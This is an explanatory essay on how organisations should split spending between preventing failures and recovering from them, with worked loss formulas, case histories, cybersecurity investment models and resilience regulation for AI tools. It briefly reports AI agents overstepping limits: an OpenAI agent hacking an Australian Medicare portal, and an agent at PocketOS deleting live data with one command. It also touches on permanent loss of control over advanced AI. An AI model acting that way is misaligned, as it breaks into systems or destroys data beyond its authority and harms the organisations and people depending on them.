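The harm in this case was small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the portal held non-sensitive information. The prime minister's department concluded in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for the gaps it exposed. The government's well-tested procedures were designed for malicious attacks, not for an incident of this kind. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email.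 The review also calls for more prevention, such as connecting fewer systems to the internet and replacing old technology.

A far worse example of late discovery comes from ordinary software. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. The failure was silent because Horizon kept producing accounts normally. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, many of them on evidence from Horizon. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once in 2024, which was a kind of rollback, but some of those people had already been to prison, and others had died.

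These cases support the claim that recovery can't start until a failure is detected, though organisations can learn to detect failures sooner. Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins, reports in its yearly *M-Trends* that the median intruder went unnoticed for 416 days in 2011 and 11 days in 2024. Some of that improvement came from ransomware gangs, who announce themselves to get paid, so it may not carry over to silent failures.

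### Damage that outruns the response

An automated system can also do damage after people have noticed the problem. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, installed new trading software in the summer of 2012, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. On 1 August, old code on that server began sending orders to the market without stopping. According to a 2013 order against the company by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

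Knight's attempt to recover made the problem worse. Staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there as well. A second person checking the installation would probably have prevented the loss. The company's systems had also sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

The PocketOS deletion was too quick for any person to stop, but a recovery measure can be automatic too. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes as automated traders sold to one another. A safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Prices steadied after the pause and then recovered, according to the joint report of the SEC and the futures regulator.

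The speed of automated systems is therefore a reason to distrust recovery that depends on people. Automatic limits, such as a cap on how many records an agent may change in an hour, can work as fast as the agent, but somebody has to set them beforehand and choose the right thing to count. A cap on trades might have saved Knight, but a similar cap on commands would not have stopped the single command that deleted PocketOS's data.

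### Does a good fallback make managers careless?

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber rings in the joints from sealing. The company's managers overruled them and wrote in their recommendation to launch that if the first ring in a joint failed to seat, a second would. The cold affected both rings, and seven astronauts died. The backup ring probably made the managers more willing to accept the risk.

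The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) gave a general account of this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. People who know that someone else will catch mistakes may take less care, and managers who have a backup may run the system harder. A clinic might skip tests of a new version of its AI scribe, for example, because doctors can always type their own notes.

The evidence that good fallbacks lead organisations to spend less on prevention is weak. Researchers have studied this kind of effect most closely in drivers. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) argued that people in safer cars drove more dangerously and cancelled out the benefit. But *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved lives, and found no significant sign that belted drivers put other people at more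 risk. Drivers also differ from managers, who may not suffer personally when a system fails. Nobody seems to have compared how much organisations with good and bad fallbacks spend on prevention.

There is at least as much evidence for the reverse effect, in which people neglect the fallback because the main system is reliable. This happened with Google's Chubby service.

### The record of prevention

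Airlines have the best-known record of prevention. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that the worldwide risk of a passenger dying in an accident or attack on a flight fell by a factor of nearly 40, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Rescue services could not have achieved this, because many crashes leave no survivors.

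It is harder to say which measures deserve the credit, since better engines, warnings of high ground, simulators and accident investigations all arrived over the same decades. Recovery also contributed, because crews practise landing after an engine has failed, and a flight that lands safely on its remaining engine doesn't count as a fatal accident. Even in crashes, passengers often survive. The US National Transportation Safety Board studied serious but survivable accidents to American airliners from 1983 to 2000 and found that more than half of the people on board lived.

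The best evidence from hospitals concerns infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein. In 2004, intensive care units in Michigan began a programme to promote five simple habits: washing hands, covering the patient fully, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin, and removing lines as soon as possible. Doctors used a checklist, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports that the average rate across 103 units fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of line use to 1.4 within 18 months.

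The Michigan study had no comparison group, and later attempts to repeat it gave mixed results. In a smaller randomised trial (Marsteller, Sexton and colleagues, 2012), infections fell considerably more in units that had started the programme than in units still waiting for it. *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) followed about 200 units in England. The infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48, but the decline didn't speed up after staff received the training. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care also fell, which the programme is unlikely to have caused. English hospitals were probably already improving for other reasons.

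| Programme | Infections per 1,000 line-days, before and after | Infections avoided a year in a unit with 3,000 line-days |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 7.7 and 1.4 | 19 |
| England, adult units | 3.7 and 1.48 | 7 |
| United States, about 1,000 units | 1.96 and 1.15 | 2 |

The last row comes from a later national programme that Berenholtz, Lubomski and colleagues described in 2014. If we take all the declines in infection rates at face value, the same habits prevented far fewer infections where the rate was already low. A hospital that has never tried the checklist should do so before buying much else, while one with hardly any infections may do more good by spending on something different.

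Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it had seen from attackers who use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These attackers were using software agents that search continuously and cheaply. An agent can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new.

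The NCSC published no count with the claim, and it sees only some attacks. The claim is still believable because it fits earlier cases. The National Audit Office concluded that NHS organisations could have prevented the WannaCry attack of 2017 with basic security, and Microsoft had released the fix two months earlier. But if organisations have known what to do for a decade and many still haven't done it, a hospital should not assume that its defences will be complete. The NCSC does not assume so either, and its *Cyber chief* (2026) calls for urgent investment in resilience.

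### What careful organisations do all day

The political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied how some organisations do dangerous work for years with hardly any accidents. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991) describes the American air traffic control system, an electricity company and navy aircraft carriers, which researchers call high-reliability organisations. These organisations can't learn mainly by trial and error, because one error may destroy them.

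On an ordinary day their staff follow written procedures and orders from above. When work gets very busy, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. For certain emergencies, staff have a third way of working that they have planned and rehearsed in detail. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. In a story often told about one ship, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. Commanders sent airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day they praised the sailor in front of the crew.

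Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this research into five habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Staff stay preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations, watch the actual work closely, commit to resilience, and defer to expertise over rank. The first three mostly help prevent failures. Commitment to resilience means training people to contain an error and improvise around it, which is recovery capacity.

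This research is useful as a description but weaker as proof. The researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they could not show that less careful organisations lacked these habits. The US Navy also has a budget for constant training that no GP practice could match.

Nuclear engineers have turned the same combination into a formal system called defence in depth. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group set out the system's five levels in a 1996 report. Each level is there in case the one before it fails.

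| Level | Aim at a nuclear plant | A rough equivalent for a clinic's referral tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults through careful design and operation | Test each new version on old letters |
| 2 | Detect abnormal running and correct it | Raise an alarm when the share of urgent letters shifts |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers foresaw | Pass all letters to staff when the tool stops |
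| 4 | Control a severe accident and limit its spread | Recheck every letter since the last good test |
| 5 | Limit harm to people outside the plant | Contact the patients whose care the error delayed |

The last two levels deal with accidents already under way, so even the nuclear industry prepares for recovery. But the group gives priority to prevention because engineers understand a plant well while it runs normally, and the further it departs from normal, the less certain they can be that any measure will work.

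The Japanese tsunami of March 2011 illustrates the case for prevention. The Fukushima Daiichi site was about 10 metres above the sea. Waves of about 14 metres flooded its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. Evacuation, the last level of defence, also caused harm. Officials have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the strain of the disaster and the evacuation, many of them old people moved from hospitals and care homes. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, but its builders had put it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. The extra height did more good than any of the emergency measures at Fukushima, though Onagawa was also lucky that one of its five outside power lines survived.

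In practice, advocates of prevention and recovery differ mostly in emphasis. Aircraft carriers and nuclear plants rehearse for emergencies, and even Wildavsky and the computer scientists who argued for recovery wanted some prevention. The two sides could agree on how to spend most of a budget, but they disagree about whether to tolerate small failures in order to learn from them, which is feasible for a web company but not for a reactor crew.

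### The trouble with zero

Prevention and recovery are more sharply opposed in a prevention-first culture, which treats every failure as avoidable and funds prevention before anything else. Many construction and oil companies have adopted a target of zero accidents, and this approach can work well. Paul O'Neill made zero injuries his main aim when he took over the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987, and by 2000 its rate of injuries that caused lost working time had fallen from 1.86 per 100 workers to 0.2. He also dismissed a senior executive who had failed to report an incident at a Mexican plant, which gave managers a reason to report problems.

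Without such a reason, a target of zero gives people a motive to hide accidents. *Accidents and fatal accidents: some paradoxes* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) found that in Finnish construction, years with fewer reported accidents tended to have more deaths. Under-reporting is a likely explanation, because minor injuries are much easier to hide than deaths. *UK construction safety: a zero paradox?* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017) compared large British building contractors and found that those with zero targets had slightly more serious accidents than those without. But the comparison covered only a few companies, and companies with dangerous projects may be more likely to adopt the target.

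A low accident count can also distract managers from the most important danger. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the site's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. Preventing trips and cuts had not reduced the risk of an explosion. A hospital that counts only its AI tools' outages could similarly overlook their wrong answers.

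If a clinic promises that its AI scribe will make no errors, a doctor who finds a false diagnosis in a note may correct it without reporting it. The clinic then never gets the report that would have led it to check everyone else's notes. Managers who believe that failure is avoidable also have little reason to pay for a morning of practice without the tool.

### When nobody could recover

The case for prevention is strongest for the most extreme failures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that humanity can't handle threats to its own survival by trial and error, because it would have no chance to learn from the error. Some researchers fear that people could permanently lose control of advanced AI. The harm from a permanent loss could not be undone, so on this view prevention must come first. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*,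 agrees that response plans are useless where regaining control is impossible. He proposes building physical safeguards beforehand, such as power-station shutdown switches that only people can operate. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience, but it is largely prevention, because it makes a permanent loss less likely.

Gruetzemacher also argues that researchers have neglected recovery because they focus almost exclusively on prevention and on making AI systems share human aims. Some losses of control might be reversible at great cost, for example by shutting down data centres, networks or even electricity. Leaders would be more willing to order this if countries had secured their supplies of food and medicine. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise distinguish a severe disaster from a permanent one. They argue that anyone predicting extinction has to explain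 why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Preparation could help at each of those points. Neither paper estimates how much it could help, and Sienicki and Sienicki add that many of the scenarios depend on abilities AI has not yet demonstrated.

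## How should the money be divided?

Most failures do not threaten humanity's survival, so an organisation can compare preventing them with recovering from them in terms of money. A clinic with €100,000 might have to choose between testing its referral tool more thoroughly and paying spare staff to take over when it fails. A short formula helps identify the facts that decide the choice.

### A model of yearly losses

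Let L be the loss that an organisation should expect in an average year:

L = λ(C + dHT)

- λ (lambda) is the number of failures a year.
- C is the harm that each failure does at once and that no recovery can repair.
- H is the harm per hour if the work simply stops.
- T is the length of the outage in hours.
- d is the fraction of the hourly harm that remains in degraded mode. A perfect fallback has a d of 0 and a useless one has a d of 1.

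Prevention lowers λ, while recovery capacity lowers d through a better fallback or T through faster restoration. The share of a failure's harm that recovery capacity can reduce is dHT / (C + dHT).

Suppose a company's AI system fails twice a year. Each failure does €0.2 million of harm at once, and a complete stop costs €0.1 million an hour. Outages last 10 hours, and the company's fallback is poor, so d is 0.8. Each failure then costs 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1 × 10) = €1.0 million, and the expected yearly loss is €2.0 million. The recoverable share is 80%.

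If failures can also disclose medical records or injure people, C might be €5 million instead. The table compares the two cases.

| | C = €0.2m | C = €5m |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | €2.0m | €11.6m |
| Recoverable share | 80% | 14% |
| Saving from halving λ | €1.0m | €5.8m |
| Saving from halving d | €0.8m | €0.8m |
| Saving from halving both | €1.4m | €6.2m |
| Saving from removing one of ten equally common causes | €0.2m | €1.2m |

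In the first case, halving both saves €1.4 million rather than €1.8 million, because a fallback is needed less often when failures are rarer. If the prevention and recovery teams calculate their savings separately, their combined estimate will be €0.4 million too high.

Suppose the fallback costs €0.3 million a year and the prevention programme €0.6 million. The fallback alone leaves the company €0.5 million better off, and prevention alone €0.4 million. Once the company has the fallback, prevention saves only another €0.6 million, which is what it costs.

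Assuming that prevention halves λ is also optimistic. If failures have ten equally common causes and the prevention money removes only one, λ falls from 2 to 1.8. That saves €0.2 million in the first case, so recovery is a much better use of the money. In the second case it saves €1.2 million, and prevention is still the better use.

At equal cost, spending on recovery is better than spending on prevention if the fraction of recoverable harm it would remove, multiplied by the recoverable share, is larger than the fraction of failures that prevention would stop. A fallback that halves the recoverable harm is worth as much as preventing 40% of failures in the first case, but only 7% in the second.

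The ranking therefore depends on the recoverable share and on how much spending changes λ. The GP practices that lost Scribe in April 2026 could do almost nothing about a database at Tandem, so spending on recovery was the better choice for them, even if much of the harm was beyond repair. PocketOS could have sharply cut the risk of a deletion at very little cost by keeping a powerful token away from its agent.

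An organisation can also change the recoverable share. If data is deleted with no backup, the loss is permanent and belongs in C, but with a tested backup the same deletion takes a few hours of work to fix and belongs in dHT.

### Which uncertainties matter

An organisation rarely knows its failure rate, λ, well. If its system failed twice last year, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one failure every four years to seven a year. This uncertainty favours neither prevention nor recovery, because the savings from both are proportional to λ. In the first case, halving λ saves 1.25 times as much as halving d, whatever the rate. The rate still affects the total budget, since at one failure every four years both measures may cost more than they save.

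Prevention helps only with the causes it targets, so an organisation that can't say why its AI tool fails should expect its prevention money to remove a smaller fraction of the failures than if it knew the causes.

C also matters a great deal, but a rough estimate may be enough. In the example with ten causes, C would have to reach €3.2 million before removing one cause saved as much as halving d. The company could have underestimated C by a factor of ten and still be right to buy the fallback.

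### When the fallback fails or starts late

The calculations so far assume that the fallback always works. Suppose instead that the company buys a fallback that should lower d to 0.4 but has a 30% chance of failing when staff need it, perhaps because the same fault has disabled both it and the AI. A failed fallback does not reduce the hourly harm, so on average d is (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.58. The yearly saving in the first case drops from €0.8 million to €0.44 million. If drills cut the chance of failure to 10%, d would be 0.46 and the company would save another €0.24 million a year, which it could compare with the yearly cost of the drills.

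A fallback also can't help until somebody switches to it. If nobody notices the failure for the first four of the ten hours, it does its full harm during that time, and halving d saves only €0.48 million. With the better fallback, noticing the failure after one hour instead of four would save another €0.36 million a year.

*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) finds, in a theoretical model of cyberattacks, that a defender does best by moving money from recovery to prevention as detection improves. The defender divides a fixed budget between making computers harder to break into and cleaning up those that attackers have entered. Alarms show which computers need cleaning, but they are sometimes wrong. When they become more accurate, the clean-up team wastes less effort on healthy machines, which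 frees money for prevention. The alarms in the model cost nothing, and an organisation that has to pay for better ones would have less left for both prevention and recovery.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) has a more extreme theorem about a defender who divides a budget between prevention and detection. Once attackers are capable enough, the best detection budget is zero. This result depends on the assumption that better detection drives attackers towards targets where the damage is irreversible. If attackers don't react that way, the argument for spending nothing on detection is much weaker.

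### Can prevention and recovery help each other?

In the simple formula, each measure reduces the value of the other. But Helfrich and Grass (2026) found in *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* that some measures work better together. In their model, a planner first spends a limited budget on preparing a group of hospitals. An attacker then chooses the most damaging attack available, and the hospitals respond as well as they can.

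The planner can buy security controls, such as firewalls and staff training, and spare capacity, such as old machines kept in storage and temporary staff. It can also arrange for hospitals to take over each other's work. Helfrich and Grass tested the options on four hospitals and combined delays, missed treatment and speed of recovery into one measure of harm.

| Preparation | Harm, compared with no preparation |
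|---|---|
| Sharing agreements only | 93% |
| Security controls only | 86% |
| Spare capacity only | 39% |
| Sharing agreements and controls | 54% |
| Spare capacity and controls | 38% |
| Spare capacity and sharing agreements | 37% |
| All three | 15% |

Sharing agreements alone remove only 7 points of harm, but they remove 23 points when a hospital group already has spare capacity and controls. In a larger test on German hospitals, stronger security everywhere pushed the attacker towards the cities, where hospitals are close enough to take each other's patients quickly. This may explain the difference.

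These results favour recovery more than they should, because Helfrich and Grass assume that an attack always happens. Their model includes the reduction in damage from security controls but not the attacks that the controls would have prevented. In the simple formula, they hold λ fixed and study the other terms.

### Self-protection and self-insurance

Economists have studied this choice since *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. These correspond closely to prevention and recovery capacity, respectively. The vocabulary can mislead, because later work such as *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues) uses "prevention" for both.

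Ehrlich and Becker were mainly interested in how self-insurance and self-protection interact with an ordinary insurance policy. A policy and self-insurance are substitutes, since both make a bad year less bad. A policy and self-protection can go together, because an insurer may charge a careful customer less. But if the insurer can't see that care, customers have less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains. An insurer could check fairly easily that a clinic's AI agent lacks permission to delete records, but it would struggle to check that doctors read AI-written notes properly before approving them.

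Bourgeon and Picard (2026), in *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability*, dispute the first of these results for accidents whose cost varies. Even where it holds, an insured organisation should be slow to drop a fallback. Insurance can pay a hospital for cancelled operations, but the patients still have to wait.

In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) applied the two ideas to countries protecting themselves against disasters. They argue that short-sighted governments tend to spend too much on softening losses and too little on preventing them, because they overlook how prevention reduces the need for other protection. A company whose recovery team ignores λ could make the same mistake.

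### The 37% limit

An organisation also has to decide how much to spend in total. The best-known answer is in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which showed that a firm should often spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss on protecting information.

The number comes from diminishing returns. Suppose every extra euro cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage, so that spending z leaves an expected loss of L × e^(−az), where a measures how well the money works. The firm should keep spending until another euro saves only one euro, which happens when aL × e^(−az) = 1. Solving this gives the best amount as a share of the expected loss:

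z / L = ln(aL) / (aL)

Here aL is the saving from the first euro spent. If that euro saves €10, the firm should spend 23% of its expected loss. If it saves less than €1, the firm should spend nothing. The share is highest, at 1/e or 36.8%, when the first euro saves e, or about €2.72.

Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two other families of formulas. The best amount to spend is often well below it. In one of their examples, a breach would cost $400,000 and has a 50% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $200,000. The firm should spend about $41,400 on prevention, or 21% of the expected loss, which lowers the chance of a breach only to 35%. The firm accepts the remaining risk because reducing it further would cost more than it saves.

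The limit depends on several assumptions:

- Even a very small sum buys some protection, so there are no fixed costs.
- The firm cares only about the average loss and not about how widely losses vary.
- No loss is catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb say that the model is not meant for protecting national or public assets.
- Money makes a breach less likely but can't make it less harmful.

The last assumption means that the 37% applies only to prevention. A fallback reduces the expected loss, which lowers the limit on prevention spending. In the first case above, that limit is €0.74 million a year. If the company first uses a fallback to halve d, the expected loss falls to €1.2 million and the limit to €0.44 million. With C at €5 million, the same fallback lowers the limit only from €4.3 million to €4.0 million.

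Gordon and Loeb also found that some information is too vulnerable to be worth protecting. In an example using their second family of formulas, with the same $400,000 loss, spending on protection is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. Above 70%, each dollar achieves too little, and a firm in their model can only accept the loss. A real organisation could buy a fallback instead, which may be the right choice for an old system with too many weaknesses to repair.

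Other researchers soon found exceptions to the limit. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered measures that remove a risk completely at a fixed price. He showed that the best spending can reach 50% of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's own conditions, and almost 100% if one technical condition is relaxed. For example, a firm should buy a €90,000 change that permanently removes an expected loss of €100,000. *SECAdvisor* (2023) says the limit does hold if the formula for breach probability is log-convex, which means that the percentage cut in risk from each extra euro never grows. Removing an AI agent's permission to delete data may not fit that condition, because it can remove nearly all of a risk in one step.

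The limit can also fail when attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and finds that a defender may do best by spending up to the whole potential loss. The 37% is therefore best treated as a warning sign, and an organisation that plans to spend more than that on prevention should be able to say which assumption fails in its case.

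### Rare disasters

An expected loss of €1 million a year could mean ten failures a year costing €0.1 million each, or a 1% chance each year of losing €100 million. In *Insurance and Catastrophes*, Zeckhauser warns that loss estimates based on past experience often fail to distinguish between such cases. An organisation that has had only small failures has no record of a large one to include in its estimate.

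Suppose a company has €10 million in reserves and a 10% chance each year of a failure that costs €9 million. Prevention would halve the chance, and recovery capacity would halve the cost. Each costs €0.2 million and cuts the average annual loss from €0.9 million to €0.45 million. But the company would not be equally safe, because a failure would still cost €9 million with prevention, compared with €4.5 million with recovery capacity.

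| | Chance of the failure | Reserves left after it |
|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 10% | €1.0m |
| Buy prevention | 5% | €0.8m |
| Buy recovery capacity | 10% | €5.3m |

If the company can't survive with less than €2 million, recovery capacity removes the danger of bankruptcy, while prevention only halves it. Prevention also leaves the company slightly poorer if the failure happens anyway, because it has paid for both the prevention and the failure. A cautious organisation therefore has a reason to prefer recovery for large losses.

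That argument holds only if recovery can reduce the loss. When most of the harm is in C, as when a hacker publishes therapy notes, a fallback barely reduces the loss, so only spending on prevention is effective. A large potential loss can therefore favour either recovery or prevention, depending again on how much of the loss is recoverable.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a way of combining all this in one calculation. Let x be spending on prevention and y spending on recovery:

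expected utility = (1 − p(x)) × U(W − x − y) + p(x) × U(W − x − y − D(y))

W is the organisation's starting wealth, p(x) is the chance of a failure and D(y) is the damage it does. U measures how much money matters to the organisation, so that losing the last million counts for more than losing the first. The organisation looks for the x and y that give the highest result. The review warns that the answer reflects the assumptions behind p, D and U rather than measurements. Anyone using the formula should vary those assumptions and check whether the answer changes.

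### Harm to other people

Organisations also tend to leave out harm to others. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports a later version of the Gordon and Loeb model that includes this harm, in which the best level of spending rises by at most 37% of the expected loss to outsiders. If the company's own expected loss is €2 million and outsiders expect to lose €8 million, the limit on prevention rises from €0.74 million to about €3.7 million, so a company that counts only its own losses could spend a fifth of what it should.

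A fallback can also move harm to outsiders, as the London trusts' use of type O blood did after the Synnovis attack. A hospital that measured d only among its own patients would overestimate how well such a fallback worked.

Which losses a planner counts also affects who receives protection. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues, 2026) models flood protection for 3,752 hospitals and nursing homes in Texas, where a planner can build floodwalls beforehand or evacuate patients during a flood. A planner who minimises financial losses gives less protection to facilities in socially vulnerable areas. Giving some weight to lost care in those areas substantially reduces the disruption at little extra cost. Organisations that use AI to serve poorer patients could have the same problem if they measure harm by lost revenue.

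### What organisations spend now

There are no reliable figures on how organisations divide their money between prevention and recovery, either for AI or for computer systems in general. The closest are cybersecurity surveys.

According to PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, a survey of business and technology leaders, 24% of organisations spend significantly more on proactive measures than on reactive ones, and 67% spend about the same on both. PwC, a consultancy, considers spending much more on proactive measures ideal.

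These figures don't measure the split between prevention and recovery. PwC counts monitoring and testing as proactive, although testing a backup is spending on recovery, and counts fines as reactive, although they add no recovery capacity. An organisation that has just had a serious attack will also report high reactive spending, whatever budget it had planned. The survey therefore gives little support to PwC's ideal ratio, which may still suit organisations whose failures do mostly irreversible harm.

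For *NIS Investments 2025*, Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite (2025) surveyed 1,080 professionals on behalf of the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The typical organisation spent 9% of its IT budget on security, and median security spending was €1.5 million. The report counts spending on hardware, software, staff and outside contractors, each of which can serve prevention or recovery. When asked about new European security rules, 50% of respondents named patching as a main challenge and 49% named business continuity, so organisations seem to find the two about equally difficult.

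Many organisations have incomplete recovery plans. In the next edition of its survey, which had 3,934 respondents in 71 countries, PwC found that 39% of organisations had fully integrated continuity plans for cyber incidents, while 84% planned to raise their security budgets in 2027.

Even if security budgets listed recovery spending separately, they would miss much of it. A hospital, for example, pays for paper forms, spare nurses and practice sessions from its ward budgets. An organisation could get a better figure for itself in an afternoon by going through its spending and marking which variable in the formula each item lowers. A staged rollout might lower both λ and C, while a support contract lowers T. Items that lower none of the variables would be worth reviewing.

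### Questions to answer for each AI use

An organisation should answer these questions separately for each tool, because a scribe and an agent with access to live data can need opposite splits between prevention and recovery.

1. If the tool failed and came back a minute later, what harm would remain? This is C, and it includes any wrong output that people had already acted on.
2. What does each further hour without the tool cost, and does the cost grow once people have used up their slack?
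3. How long would it take somebody to notice that the tool had stopped, and how long to notice that its answers had become wrong?
4. How much of the work could today's staff do tomorrow morning without it?
5. How likely is the fallback to fail when staff need it, and could the same fault disable both?
6. Which causes of failure can the organisation remove itself, and what fraction of all failures do they produce?
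7. Who outside the organisation would be harmed, by the failure or by the fallback?
8. Could a single failure close the organisation, and would recovery make that failure smaller?
9. What would the next €10,000 save if it went to prevention, and what would it save if it went to recovery? If neither would save €10,000, the organisation should keep the money.

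## Will organisations pay for recovery unless rules make them?

An organisation could answer all nine questions honestly and still buy too little recovery capacity, because it pays the full price of a fallback but may bear only part of the harm from an outage. The company in the last section's example could spend €0.3 million a year on a fallback that saves €0.8 million. If 70% of the harm falls on customers and other outsiders, the company saves only €0.24 million and has no financial reason to buy the fallback. The same is true of prevention. Halving the failure rate would cost €0.6 million and save €1.0 million, but the company would keep only €0.3 million of that. Harm to outsiders is therefore a reason for rules on both recovery and prevention.

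Recovery has a further disadvantage when an organisation buys AI to save on staff, because the best fallback is often the people whose wages it hoped to save. A manager who keeps two spare letter sorters sees their cost every month but may not need them for a year. *Hospitals Largely Reported Addressing Requirements for EHR Contingency Plans* (2016), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes a similar difficulty at a hospital that inspectors visited in 2015. The hospital found duplicate hardware and software hard to pay for, particularly because it had never had an outage that required them.

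Contracts do little to correct this. In 2025 the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic capped what the company could owe a customer at roughly the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Under such terms, a clinic that pays £6,000 a year for an AI tool could recover about £6,000 at most, however much harm an outage did. Where a contract includes an uptime promise, the usual remedy is a refund of part of the monthly fee. A 10% refund would give this clinic £50. A provider still pays refunds and loses reputation when an outage affects every customer at once, but no single customer's loss matters much to it.

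Some organisations do pay without a rule. In the same 2015 survey, 57% of American hospitals had a read-only copy of their records for use in outages, which the law did not specifically require. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that Form3, a payments company, runs its services across several cloud providers at once. But its customers include banks that must satisfy regulators about their own resilience, so rules may be part of the reason.

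A large enough loss can also motivate an organisation to pay for recovery. TSB, a British bank, locked many customers out of their accounts in 2018 when it moved them to a new computer system. The failure cost the bank about £330 million that year, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. This motive is weaker for hospitals, because patients in an ambulance rarely choose a hospital by how reliable its computers are.

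### What the rules require

| Rule | Applies to | Recovery | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers and other large financial firms | Firms must keep disruption to important services within limits they set | Firms may count them |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms | Target recovery times and yearly tests | Covers corrupted data but sets no error limit |
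| US HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals, clinics, health insurers and their suppliers | Backups, plans to restore data and an emergency mode | Protects records from improper changes |
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk AI | A way to stop the system, with backups optional | Requires appropriate accuracy |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Anyone, voluntarily | Plans for response, recovery and suppliers' failures | Recommends measuring and monitoring accuracy |

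British financial rules are the most useful model for recovery. A firm names its important services, such as customer payments, and sets an impact tolerance for each. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, defines the tolerance by the point where further disruption would cause intolerable harm to clients or put the financial system at risk. Firms therefore have to plan around harm to other people, which they might otherwise leave out of their budgets.

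Firms must also test whether they could stay within each tolerance in "severe but plausible" disruptions. Suppose a bank decides that customers can go without payments for 24 hours, but every payment passes through an AI fraud checker that would take three days to replace. The bank would fail the test even if the checker had never broken down. Since the test assumes that the disruption has already happened, a firm can't pass it through better prevention alone.

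DORA, which has applied since January 2025, has separate articles on prevention, detection, recovery and backups. Firms must restore backups on systems separate from the originals, and must plan how to leave any supplier that supports an important function. Contracts with these suppliers must include performance targets and require the supplier to test its own contingency plans, so a firm can't accept standard terms that leave these out.

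Shelby points out that DORA and the FCA's resilience rules both apply to AI systems that support financial services, and treat them like any other technology. The FCA has declined to write separate rules for AI because the technology changes too quickly.

### Suppliers that many firms share

A bank has little control over a supplier that half its competitors also use. The UK therefore has a separate regime for critical third parties, in which regulators oversee the suppliers directly. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks a failure there could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

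The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, regulators can gather information from these companies, assess their ability to recover and enforce rules on them. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

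None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft and Google sell AI models through their clouds, but the oversight covers only services the Treasury considers systemic, so it may not cover a bank's chatbot. It does not protect a bank that rents a model directly from OpenAI.

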